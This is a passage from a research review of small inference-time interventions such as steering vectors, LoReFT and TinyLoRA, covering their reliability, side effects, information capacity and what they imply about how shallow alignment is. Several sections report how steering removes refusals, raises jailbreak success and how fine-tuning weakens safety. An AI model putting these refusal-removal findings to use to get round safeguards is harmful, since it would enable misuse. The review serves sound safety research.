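Some of the failures come from the answer format. The researchers balanced the labels, so that the answer showing the behaviour was "A" as often as "B" and "Yes" as often as "No". The vectors still worked better with one label than with the other, and the better label varied by behaviour. For some behaviours, this difference accounts for much of the variation between questions.

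Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, ran a similar test with 36 sets of questions on Llama-2 Chat 7B. Steering shifted the model the wrong way on about a third of all questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Changing the prompts used to compute the vector didn't help. Seven kinds of prompt gave vectors that often pointed in quite different directions but performed about equally well.

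These percentages show only the direction of each change, not its size. If m rises by 1.5 on two-thirds of the questions and falls by 1 on the rest, the average still rises by 0.67. A question also counts as a failure if m falls slightly but the model's answer stays the same, so the share of answers that got worse is probably well below a third.

Braun and colleagues found two measurements that predict how well a steering vector will work, and a developer can compute both in advance from the training data alone. The first is how closely the differences between paired representations align in direction. If the differences point in many directions, their average describes few of them well. The second is how far apart the two groups of representations lie along the steering vector, relative to the spread within each group. The vector is less reliable when the groups overlap more.

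In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same experiments, Braun (2025) concludes that a single fixed direction is too simple to represent many behaviours. The results are consistent with that conclusion, but they are correlations from one model.

Neither team measured how often a prompt or a LoRA pushes answers the wrong way on these questions. Both methods presumably sometimes do, so the one-third figure isn't evidence against small edits in particular. The teams also didn't test trained vectors, which did much better than averaged ones on AxBench. Braun and colleagues expect their findings to apply to BiPO, but they are unsure about methods that use projections, such as LoReFT.

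### New prompts and new models

Developers will often use a vector with prompts unlike the ones they computed it from. Tan and colleagues tested this by adding instructions, in the system prompt or the user's message, that asked for more or less of the behaviour. The behaviours that were easy to steer before the change mostly stayed easy to steer. The rank correlation was 0.89 on Llama and 0.69 on Qwen, where 1 would mean that the order of the behaviours stayed the same. Rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the effects, which shrank on average, especially on Qwen.

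Vectors also tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, though the relationship was weak. If it holds, it's awkward, because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't already show.

Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model were mostly easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Each model had its own vector, so the correlation suggests that some behaviours are harder to steer than others, but it doesn't show that a vector made for one model would work on another.

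Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They studied two kinds of vector meant to replace worked examples in a prompt. To make a task vector, a researcher gives the model several examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and saves a hidden representation from one layer. When the model then gets a new question without examples, the saved representation replaces its own. To make a function vector, the researcher combines the average outputs of selected attention heads, the parallel units in an attention layer. The researcher then adds this vector to the model's representation instead of replacing it.

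The researchers compared the model steered by each vector with the same model given five examples in its prompt. The table shows how often, across 11 tasks, the steered model recovered a given share of the prompted model's accuracy.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
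| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Even with the best settings, function vectors did worse than five examples in the prompt in nearly three-quarters of cases. The search also favoured the vectors, because the researchers tried 2,048 combinations of layer, strength and number of heads on a 32-layer model and kept the best score on 50 test questions. They found no feature of the models' design that explained which ones failed, though task vectors worked fairly well on all seven of the larger models they tested them on.

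Results from one model family can be misleading, even for a method that adds no vector. DoLa, which compares the predictions of early and late layers to make answers more factual, raised the original Llama 7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 26% to 32%. Of the nine other models Da Silva and colleagues tried it on, one improved, five stayed the same and three got worse.

Da Silva and colleagues did not test trained edits. In the AxBench follow-up, LoReFT did badly on the larger Gemma-3 models while a single trained vector did well, so having few trained parameters can't by itself explain a failure to transfer.

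### What editing every token does to general ability

Most steering vectors act on every token of the prompt and the answer. Bao and colleagues measured how much of a model's general ability survived under such vectors and under their own vectors, which act only on the prompt. They used shortened versions of MMLU and GSM8K and averaged the results over 50 inserted concepts. The vectors in this table were trained on unpaired example answers.

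| Method | Gemma2-2B: MMLU | Gemma2-2B: GSM8K | Gemma2-9B: MMLU | Gemma2-9B: GSM8K | Qwen2.5-32B: MMLU | Qwen2.5-32B: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 54.0% | 79.0% | 74.0% | 93.0% | 74.0% | 97.0% |
| Steering prompt | 53.7% | 61.0% | 62.1% | 88.6% | 63.8% | 93.4% |
| Vector on prompt tokens only | 52.9% | 50.5% | 55.4% | 68.4% | 58.4% | 78.2% |
| Vector on every token | 41.5% | 10.7% | 54.2% | 8.6% | 41.1% | 6.6% |

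Editing every token almost destroyed the models' arithmetic. The vector changes the representation of each token the model generates, which affects the choice of the next token. Later tokens also attend to the altered representation. In a long solution, these small changes have many chances to cause a mistake. If the vector had a 1% chance of causing a mistake at each token, only about 13% of 200-token solutions would be free of mistakes. Multiple-choice questions need much less writing, which may be why MMLU scores fell by 13 to 33 points while GSM8K scores fell by 68 to 90.

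A prompt-only vector leaves the generated tokens alone, and Bao and colleagues report that it disturbs the model's attention patterns less.

Part of the damage comes from the task itself, since bringing an unrelated concept into a maths solution is a distraction with any method. The steering prompt also lowered scores, but by less. On Qwen2.5-32B, it lowered the GSM8K score by 3.6 points, compared with 18.8 for the prompt-only vector. The experiment did not include LoRA or LoReFT, so it can't show whether they would do less damage.

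The number of edited tokens matters even within the prompt. On Gemma2-9B, editing every prompt token inserted the concept more strongly than editing four, with a concept score of 1.41 out of 2 compared with 1.14. But it made the rest of the answer worse, and the overall score, which also covers relevance and fluency, was 0.71 compared with 0.92 for four tokens.

A developer can't get the same benefit by taking an ordinary vector and applying it to fewer tokens. Bao and colleagues found that the two kinds of vector have different best directions, so a prompt-only vector needs its own training. When they trained both kinds on pairs of answers, the prompt-only vectors scored higher on AxBench:

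| Method | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| Vector on every token | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| Vector on prompt tokens only | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

### Long prompts and long answers

An edit to four tokens might have little effect when the prompt contains a thousand others. The GSM8K prompts in this experiment averaged about 1,000 tokens, so Bao and colleagues also used them to check whether the concept still appeared in a relevant, fluent answer. With the vectors from the table on general ability, the overall scores were:

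| Method | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering prompt | 1.03 | 1.33 | 1.47 |
| Vector on every token | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Vector on prompt tokens only | 0.36 | 0.49 | 1.04 |

On Gemma2-9B, the prompt-only vectors had scored 0.86 on AxBench's short requests, so they lost over 40% of their score. On Qwen2.5-32B, they scored about the same on both. The researchers attribute this to the larger model's greater ability, but Qwen2.5-32B also comes from a different family, and comparing three models can't separate the two explanations.

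Written instructions did best on all three models. A thousand tokens is also short for a long-context test, since many documents and conversations are much longer. The results don't show whether editing four tokens would still be enough in a 10,000-token context.

Long answers are a separate problem. In the only direct comparison with LoRA on long output, a writing test by Lanpouthakoun and colleagues, LoRA was more dependable than DiReFT when both could act only on the prompt.

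### Side effects on other safety behaviours

Researchers often check for side effects with MMLU, a test of knowledge. Bounhar and colleagues, for example, report that YaPO caused no measurable drop in MMLU scores. But a model can keep its knowledge and still become more sycophantic or easier to misuse.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, built a broader test from 18 datasets, covering areas such as refusal, bias, sycophancy, moral judgement and political views. They applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Each vector aimed to reduce hallucination, reduce bias or remove refusals, and the researchers measured what else changed:

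side effect = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

The average covers every dataset outside the target area. It counts improvements as well as losses, and one large change can dominate it. If nine datasets stay the same and a tenth moves by 32 points, the result is about 10 points.

Reasoning scores changed by less than two points on this measure. Scores for social behaviours, such as sycophancy, and for moral and political judgements changed by more than ten points on Llama and about five on the other models. The largest drop on a social behaviour was 76%. Vectors meant to reduce hallucination also shifted political answers to the left on Gemma and to the right on Llama.

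The most widespread side effects came from removing refusals, which Siu and colleagues included to test how easily someone can jailbreak a model. A developer trying to make a model safer would not do this, so the largest figures may overstate the side effects of well-intentioned steering.

Differences between the two experiments may explain why the effect on reasoning was small in one, while performance on GSM8K collapsed in the other. Siu and colleagues' main reasoning tests were multiple-choice, and they rejected any setting that changed the model's response to ordinary requests too much. Without that filter, side effects often more than doubled.

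They also tried applying the edit only when a prompt resembled the kind it was meant for. For removing refusals, this was as effective as unfiltered steering, and its side effects were close to those of filtered steering. It worked poorly for bias, because questions that test for bias look much like ordinary requests, so the edit was applied too often.

Fine-tuning has side effects too. Siu and colleagues cite earlier findings that supervised fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety and that reinforcement learning from human feedback can make it more sycophantic. They did not test fine-tuned or prompted models on their own benchmark, so their results can't show which method causes the most damage.

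### Why harmless vectors can weaken refusals

The name of a behaviour doesn't reliably indicate whether steering a model towards it will make the model less safe. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* found that steering lowered the success rate of jailbreaks by as much as 50 percentage points in some cases and raised it by as much as 57 in others. A vector for self-awareness made jailbreaks more successful, while one for coordinating with other AI systems made them less successful.

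The geometry of the vectors predicts these effects much better. The researchers computed a refusal direction by subtracting the average representation of harmless requests from that of harmful ones. Jailbreaks tended to succeed more often when a steering vector pointed away from this direction. Under one simple kind of attack, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 on five of the six models, but close to zero on the smallest, Qwen2.5 3B.

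Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, used this idea to repair steering vectors. Subtracting the known refusal direction helped only a little, so they trained a new direction r, of length one, and removed it from the steering vector v:

v* = v − (r · v)r

Training chooses r so that the steered model refuses harmful requests at least as often as the original, keeps the vector's intended effect, and does not refuse more harmless requests. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, on average and in the worst case.

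| Model | No steering: average | No steering: worst | Steered: average | Steered: worst | Corrected: average | Corrected: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 43.5% | 35.0% | 63.5% | 15.7% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 20.6% | 26.8% | 59.5% | 7.5% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 4.7% | 12.5% | 51.2% | 2.3% | 8.3% |

The corrected vector left both Qwen models slightly or clearly safer than they were without steering. On Llama, it removed most of the damage. The evaluation included kinds of attack absent from training, which makes it less likely that the correction works only on familiar prompts. But the evaluation covered only three behaviours, which Li and Kasneci chose because they were the easiest to steer.

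The correction has as many trained parameters as a steering vector, or 4,096 on Llama-3.1-8B. At least for these behaviours, avoiding the side effect depended on including harmful and harmless requests in the training and didn't require more parameters.

### Resisting adversarial prompts

A steering vector can resist one attack while making another easier. RePS vectors held up better than a system prompt when users told the model to ignore its instructions. Bao and colleagues ran a related test in which the user asked the model to leave out the inserted concept. Prompting was again the weakest defence, and the strongest was a vector trained on pairs of answers and applied to every token at full strength.

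That kind of vector also left the models with almost no ability to do arithmetic. Bao and colleagues reduced its factor to 80% and 50%, but this did not resolve the conflict between robustness and general ability. Prompt-only vectors gave more robustness for a given level of ability, but they did not resolve the conflict either.

In these tests, the user attacked the behaviour the vector was meant to produce. Li and Kasneci's attacks targeted the model's refusals, which the vectors were not meant to change, and the uncorrected vectors weakened those refusals. A developer who adds a vector to control a model's tone would need to test both whether users can override the tone and whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. None of these experiments tests a LoRA against the same attacks.

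### Surviving later fine-tuning

A steering vector may not have the same effect if a developer later fine-tunes the model's weights for another purpose, because the vector was fitted to the old hidden representations. Direct tests of this are hard to find.

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. Preventative steering adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning, to reduce how far training shifts the weights towards that trait, and then removes the vector. The researchers fine-tuned three models on data that encourages either sycophancy or hallucination. The table shows how often each model then gave harmful help on HarmBench, a set of dangerous requests.

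| Model | Sycophancy data, no vector | Hallucination data, no vector | Hallucination data, strongest vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 61% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 72% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 91% | 6% |

Training data alone made a large difference to safety, although neither dataset was meant to teach models to answer dangerous requests. Adding the hallucination vector during training prevented much of the harm. It did less to prevent hallucination itself, which stayed at 70% or more on the researchers' scale. MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 points when the researchers varied the vector's strength, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the change in safety.

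Each result comes from a single run, and different safety tests sometimes gave conflicting findings. When Tang and colleagues used the sycophancy vector on Qwen2.5-14B, the final HarmBench score was the same as at the start, but unsafe answers on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%.

The original models' refusals came from their developers' training, and Tang and colleagues conclude that training on the hallucination data appears to have substantially weakened them. Weight-based alignment therefore also risks losing a behaviour under later training. It is still unknown whether a tiny edit is more fragile.

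Tang and colleagues came close to testing this. They also subtracted vectors while the model was running, which brought the unwanted trait below 6%, but they tried this only on the original models. Applying the same vectors to the fine-tuned models would show whether the effect survives. For a fair comparison, a LoRA and a system prompt would have to go through the same later training.

### Who can remove the edit

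Whoever runs the model can remove an inference-time edit at any time. LoReFT's trained parameters are stored in a separate file, and the original weights are unchanged, so running the model without that file restores its original behaviour. This matters most when a developer releases a model for download, because the developer can't make users apply the edit.

Removing a system prompt or an unmerged LoRA is just as easy. A merged LoRA or a fully fine-tuned model has no separate part to remove, but anyone with the original weights can still go back to them. Training a behaviour into the weights doesn't guarantee that it will last either. In Siu and colleagues' experiments, the two steering methods that were best at removing refusals made Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B comply with more than half of a set of harmful requests, up from less than 5% for both models before steering.

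People who use a model only through a company's website can change what they type but can't access the hidden representations, so the edit stays in place until the company removes it.

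## How much information fits in a tiny intervention?

*ReFT* describes, in an appendix, an intervention with 4,097 trained parameters that made LLaMA-7B recite the opening of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The intervention changed one token's representation in one layer, and the model then wrote 2,048 tokens of the book without a mistake. An intervention with few trained parameters can therefore greatly change what a model writes, but it is harder to tell how much of the text came from those parameters and how much the model already knew.

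### Reciting a book from one edited token

The experiment used the simplified version of LoReFT that writes a constant along its direction:

h ← h + Rᵀ(b − Rh)

At rank 1, R is a single direction with 4,096 entries and b is one number. The prompt was a short label, "ALIC#ID1->", and the edit acted on its last token. Training went through the passage 1,000 times. The score was the share of the passage the model reproduced before its first mistake.

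A rank-1 edit can normally change a representation along only one direction. This doesn't limit the edit here, because the prompt never changes and so h is the same vector every time. Training can set the direction through R and the distance through b, so the edit can move h to any point in the space. Every token the model generates afterwards can attend to the result.

With the edit in most layers, both LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B recited 2,048 tokens perfectly. The 7B model failed abruptly beyond that length. The researchers suspect the cause is how the model encodes positions or the length of its pretraining texts, so the limit may come from the model rather than the edit. They also guessed the training settings instead of tuning them, so a better-trained edit might hold more.

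The models did much worse when the researchers scrambled the book's words. With random tokens, they could recite only about 128.

### Why random text is harder to store

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the information needed to specify the actual one is

bits = −log₂(probability)

If the model already gives the right word a probability of one half, the edit has to supply one bit. A random token from LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits, and the model's training on English doesn't reduce that. The 128 random tokens therefore amount to about 1,900 bits. *ReFT* greatly understates the result by describing it as over 128 bits.

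If this edit could hold at most 1,900 bits, the *Alice* passage would have to take less than one bit per token. That is very little for ordinary prose, and the researchers suggest the model had probably seen the book in pretraining.

The same kind of edit also stored a lookup table. Each prompt contained a different number, and the correct answer was a random token assigned to that number. One edit could hold up to 256 pairs, with near-perfect recall at one layer of the 13B model. That is about 3,800 bits, twice as many as in the random sequence. The edit writes the same value along R for every prompt, so the frozen model has to distinguish the prompts using information the edit didn't change.

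Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tested whether having seen a text in pretraining makes it easier to store. They trained one input vector for each text, placed it where a prompt would go, and looked for the longest text that a frozen model could recover. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, whose vectors have 4,096 entries:

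| Text | Longest text recovered | Information supplied by the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Books from Project Gutenberg | 1,568 tokens | 4,866 bits |
| Fan fiction published after October 2024 | 1,568 tokens | 4,769 bits |
| Random words | 792 tokens | 4,541 bits |

The model recovered equally long passages from the books, which it may have seen in pretraining, and from the fan fiction, which it can't have seen. So it relied on its general ability to predict English rather than on memory of the texts. The vector supplied about the same number of bits in all three cases, but those bits were enough to recover twice as much text when the model could predict part of it.

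*Alice* may still be a special case, since it is far better known than most old books. The gap between *Alice* and random tokens was sixteenfold, compared with twofold here. But random words are easier to recover than random tokens, and Kuratov and colleagues also used a more lenient test, counting a text as recovered if the model predicted 99% of its tokens when given the correct preceding ones.

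In these tests, a trained number held about 1.2 bits of information, although a 16-bit number could in principle hold 16. The amount also depends on the model, so two interventions with the same parameter count can store very different amounts. A vector for Pythia-2.8B, an older model, could hold only 128 tokens of a book, while one for the smaller Llama 3.2 1B could hold 512.

### Thirteen numbers that change billions of weights

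Improving a skill that a model already has may take much less information than storing a text. Morris and colleagues used TinyLoRA to train as few as one parameter, and training just one raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K by about 4%.

TinyLoRA builds on the idea of intrinsic dimension. A task's intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of trained values that can reach a chosen share of full performance when a fixed rule spreads them over all of a model's weights. Morris and colleagues cite Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, who used the idea in 2020 to explain why fine-tuning language models works so well.

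TinyLoRA's fixed rule comes partly from the model itself. A singular value decomposition breaks a weight matrix W into pairs of directions, one for the input and one for the output, each with a strength. TinyLoRA takes the r strongest pairs and changes the matrix to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

V contains the input directions, U the output directions and Σ the strengths, and all three are frozen. Each P is a frozen r by r matrix of random numbers that mixes the directions differently. The paper calls the stack of u matrices a fixed random tensor. Only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ are trained.

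The main experiments used r = 2, because keeping more directions made the results worse. With u = 1, training adjusts one number per matrix, and changing that number alters almost every entry of W.

Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven such matrices in each, or 196 in total. Training one number per matrix gives 196 parameters, a size that appears in the results. Sharing each number among up to 16 matrices would reduce the total to 13. Those 13 numbers change billions of weights, but only in ways the frozen parts allow.

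The size of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's gain on GSM8K is uncertain, because Morris and colleagues give its score before training as 76% in the text and 88.2% in a table. The table lists 76.0% for the smaller 3B model, though the match may be a coincidence.

GSM8K is also too easy to be very informative here, since full fine-tuning reached 91.7% in that table. Harder tests are more informative. The models below were trained by reinforcement learning on difficult maths problems, and the average score covers GSM8K, MATH-500 and four other maths tests.

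| Trained numbers | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Minerva | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2 | 64.6 | 25.7 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 27.1 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 37.1 | 53.2 |
| 100,352 | 92.8 | 78.0 | 37.1 | 54.6 |
| 7.6 billion (full fine-tuning) | 91.7 | 78.2 | 38.6 | 55.2 |

Training 13 parameters produced about two-thirds of full fine-tuning's average gain, and training 196 produced 87% of it. But training 13 barely improved the score on Minerva. The scores for the untrained and fully fine-tuned models come from another team, and if that team ran its evaluation differently, some of the apparent gain could come from the difference.

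Steering vectors trained with reinforcement learning can also come close to full fine-tuning. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports this for nearly all the combinations of model and maths dataset it covers. In a few cases, including Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, the vectors fell noticeably short and LoRA made up the difference. The paper interprets its results by assuming that a vector can only amplify features the model already has. The random-token test counts against a strict version of that assumption, because every token in the sequence was already in the model's vocabulary but their order had to come from the edit.

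Part of what such vectors learn is simple. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) found that a vector trained at the last layer mainly affects the first token of the answer, making openings such as "To" and "Step" more probable. Asking the model to work step by step might have some of the same effect. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that with TinyLoRA, the model may already be able to solve the problems and need only a change of style, perhaps towards longer answers.

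### Why the training signal matters

Reinforcement learning beat supervised training by eight points on GSM8K when each trained 13 parameters. Morris and colleagues think this is because supervised training makes the model absorb far more information, most of it irrelevant to getting the answer right.

Supervised training rewards the model for predicting every token of a written solution, so it rewards matching the wording, layout and order of the steps as well as the method. Because the example doesn't show which of these made the answer correct, a small update has to use its capacity on all of them.

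In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each problem and learns only which ones were right, so each answer provides at most one bit of information about reward. With 7,500 problems, four answers to each and three passes through the data, the GSM8K run supplied at most 90,000 bits. Features that lead to correct answers consistently coincide with reward, while the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel out.

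This is a hypothesis, and the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. In reinforcement learning, the model also learns from its own answers instead of someone else's. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training might behave differently if it used text the model had written.

A later experiment suggests that this second difference matters. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained a rank-64 LoRA by reinforcement learning, then trained a TinyLoRA version of the same base model to imitate it. The TinyLoRA model wrote its own answers, and the larger LoRA supplied a target for each token in them.

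This gives the model much more information than one verdict per answer. On maths problems, it earned about 10% more reward on average than reinforcement learning after the same number of training steps. It should have done worse if tiny updates worked only because the signal was sparse. Zhu and colleagues set u to 16, so their updates were larger than the 13-number update, and the result might not hold at the smallest sizes.

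The experiment applied TinyLoRA to programming, general knowledge and database queries as well as maths, using Qwen3.5-4B. The small versions kept 84% to 97% of the larger LoRAs' accuracy. All four tasks have answers that a program can check, so the results don't show whether an update this small could teach a model to hold a good conversation or to refuse the right requests.

### Could the model have seen the problems before?

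TinyLoRA works much better on Qwen models than on Llama models. According to Morris and colleagues, Qwen needs about a tenth as many trained parameters to reach the same performance. When they trained 100 parameters in the 3B models, Qwen averaged 74% on GSM8K and Llama 60%. With fewer than five trained parameters, Llama barely improved.

One possible reason is that Qwen's pretraining data included problems like those in the test. Training a few parameters might then be enough to bring out solutions the model had already learned. Morris and colleagues raise this possibility and cite earlier evidence for it, but also say that differences in architecture or other parts of pretraining could be responsible. Their experiments can't separate these explanations, but running TinyLoRA on problems written after the model's release would help, as the recent fan fiction did in the memorisation tests.

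The developer had also instruction-tuned the starting model. Training 13 parameters was enough to improve this already aligned model at maths, but a base model might need many more.

### From parameters to bits

The parameter count is a poor measure of information because it ignores precision. Thirteen parameters take up 208 bits at 16-bit precision and 416 bits at 32-bit precision. Morris and colleagues got better results for a given number of bits by training fewer parameters at 32-bit precision. The count is also no use for comparing an intervention with a prompt, which contains information but has no trained parameters.

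Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a measure that covers both. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. When the program can use a model with weights θ, this becomes

C(T at score δ, given θ) = the smallest length of P for which P, using θ, scores at least δ on T

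The count excludes the model's weights and standard software libraries but includes everything else, such as the Python script and any prompt, examples or trained parameters it needs.

The researchers built three kinds of programs: some contained a prompt, some contained trained LoRA weights, and some contained training examples and fine-tuned the model on them at each run. The researchers compressed the prompts and examples using the model's own predictions, so text the model predicts well takes very few bits.

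A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes, less than most paragraphs of text) was enough for Olmo3-32B, an open model, to score 72.2% on GSM8K. Without any intervention, the three base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. Some of the improvement presumably comes from showing a base model what an answer should look like.

Most of those 4,358 bits may not describe the task. The paper doesn't name the method behind the 72.2% score, but its shortest programs generally used prompts. If this one did, the script for running the prompt took 3,704 bits and the compressed prompt took the other 654.

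Raising the score further, to 78.4%, took a program of about 1.2 million bits, roughly 275 times as long. On IFEval, the test of explicit instructions, the models needed slightly more than 10 million bits to reach their best scores. A later comparison in the same paper gives 25 million bits for Olmo3-7B.

On the same scale, at 16 bits per number, the interventions in this report have the following sizes:

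| Intervention | Trained numbers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest TinyLoRA in the table above | 13 | 208 |
| One steering vector for Llama-2 7B | 4,096 | 65,536 |
| LoReFT on Llama-2 7B | 262,176 | 4.2 million |
| LoRA in the LoReFT comparison | 8,388,608 | 134 million |
| Full fine-tuning of Llama-2 7B | 6.7 billion | 108 billion |

LoReFT is much smaller than LoRA. It is more than 900 times as large as the program that scored 72.2% on GSM8K, but less than half the size of the programs that did best on IFEval. The IFEval comparison fits a later result, in which a DiReFT with the same number of trained parameters as LoReFT fell behind larger LoRAs on that benchmark. These comparisons involve different models and training data, so they give only a rough sense of scale.

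The figures in the table also leave out the code. A program applying TinyLoRA's 208 bits would have to decompose the weight matrices and regenerate the random matrices. The scripts that Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured were 2,080 to 8,376 bits long, so the code would probably be many times as long as the trained numbers.

### What a short program doesn't measure

All the measured lengths are upper bounds, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every task. The sizes in the table are upper bounds too, because each number holds at most 16 bits. Zhu and colleagues rounded their trained numbers to five possible values, or about 2.3 bits each, with a small loss of accuracy. If LoReFT's numbers could be rounded the same way, which nobody seems to have tested, its size would fall from 4.2 million bits to about 600,000.

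The program's length also excludes the work of finding it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues had 395,000 maths examples to draw on and tried many settings, but counted only what the finished program contained. Zhu and colleagues used a large LoRA to find good solutions before training the small version, and the large LoRA does not count towards the result's size. A short program can also be slow to run, particularly if it fine-tunes the model each time it runs.

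Program length also depends heavily on the starting model. For the instruction-tuned versions of Olmo3-7B and SmolLM3, a smaller open model, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the scores. The base version of Olmo3-7B needed about five million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, and the base version of SmolLM3 needed 50 billion. The developers' training had already put most of the necessary information into the instruction-tuned models' weights, which don't count toward the program's length. That training included data for both GSM8K and IFEval, which probably explains part of the difference.

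One thing a small size does provide is protection against overfitting. An update of a few hundred bits can't memorise the answers to thousands of training problems, so if it does well on them, it should also do well on new problems of the same kind. Zhu and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. For an update of C bits trained on m problems, accuracy on new problems should fall below accuracy on the training problems by no more than about

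√(C × ln 2 / 2m)

plus some smaller terms. For 208 bits and GSM8K's 7,500 training problems, this comes to about 10 percentage points. For LoReFT's 4.2 million bits and 64,000 examples, it comes to more than 400 points, which guarantees nothing. LoReFT may still generalise well, but its size doesn't prove it.

On the four tasks Zhu and colleagues tested, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's and 6 to 11 points below what the small models actually achieved. The guarantee covers only new problems from the same source as the training problems, so it doesn't extend to unfamiliar requests or to users trying to make the model misbehave.

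## Does a small budget show that alignment is shallow?

If a few thousand trained numbers can make a model behave like an aligned one, it is tempting to conclude that alignment is only a thin layer over what the model learned in pretraining. The argument has four steps:

1. A tiny intervention produces the behaviour.
2. So the model already held what the behaviour needs.
3. So alignment only selects among behaviours the model already had.
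4. So alignment is shallow and easy to undo.

The experiments with LoReFT and DiReFT support the opening claim for some behaviours, such as answering simple requests, but not for others, such as writing to a requested length. The conclusion also depends on what "shallow" means, and people use the word for at least five properties:

| Meaning of "shallow" | What to measure |
|---|---|
| The change contains little information | The bits needed to describe it |
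| Few directions control the behaviour | The directions in the hidden representations that switch it on or off |
| The change affects few output tokens | The difference from the base model at each position in the answer |
| The behaviour is easy to remove | The further training or editing that undoes it |
| The behaviour fails in new situations | What the model does when aims conflict in ways its training examples didn't cover |

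A trained-parameter budget measures none of these directly, and a model can be shallow in one sense and deep in another.

### What pretraining supplies

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

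To test the hypothesis, the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no reinforcement learning. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other systems on 300 prompts and rated its answer as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, Google Bard's 58% of the time and text-davinci-003's 65% of the time. LIMA could also hold a coherent conversation over several turns, although its training examples were all single exchanges.

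These results show that a thousand examples can be enough, but they don't show where the abilities came from. Vergara-Browne and colleagues provide better evidence of this by applying the same adaptation methods to Olmo3-7B's pretrained weights and to random ones. The best scores on GSM8K were 67.6% with the pretrained weights and 1.1% with the random ones; on IFEval, they were 68.5% and 26.6%. The random weights presumably did better on IFEval because text can satisfy some formatting rules without making much sense.

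They define the information that a model with weights θ holds about a task T as

I(T at score δ; θ) = C(T at score δ) − C(T at score δ, given θ)

where C is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score. If a task needs a very long program on its own but only a short one when the program can use the model, the model supplies the difference. This is the soundest version of the step from a small edit to what the model already held. Nobody has a good estimate of the first term for a task like GSM8K, but the result with random weights suggests that it is large.

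*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one. Unlike TinyLoRA, this method doesn't use directions from the model's own weights. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits from a single example can elicit much of a model's best performance if the model already has the ability.

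This is evidence that pretraining supplies most of what such tasks need. But TinyLoRA and BiPO start from chat models, so their small number of trained parameters can't show that alignment training contributed little. LoReFT's AlpacaEval run avoids this problem because it starts from a base model.

### Did the model already have the ability?

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) argue that the hypothesis holds for style but not for ability. They trained the base version of Llama-3 8B on either LIMA's 1,000 examples or 1,000 examples of the task being tested. The tasks were GSM8K and SubQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning. GPT-4o also judged which of the two models gave better answers.

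| Training data | GSM8K: correct | GSM8K: preferred by GPT-4o | SubQA: correct | SubQA: preferred by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA examples | 14.7% | 84.4% | 21% | 20% |
| Task examples | 46.5% | 0.24% | 36% | 57% |

As the judge, GPT-4o overwhelmingly preferred the model that was usually wrong on maths, although its preference matched the accuracy on SubQA. A high win rate could therefore make a model look aligned after a thousand examples when it has learned only to sound like an assistant.

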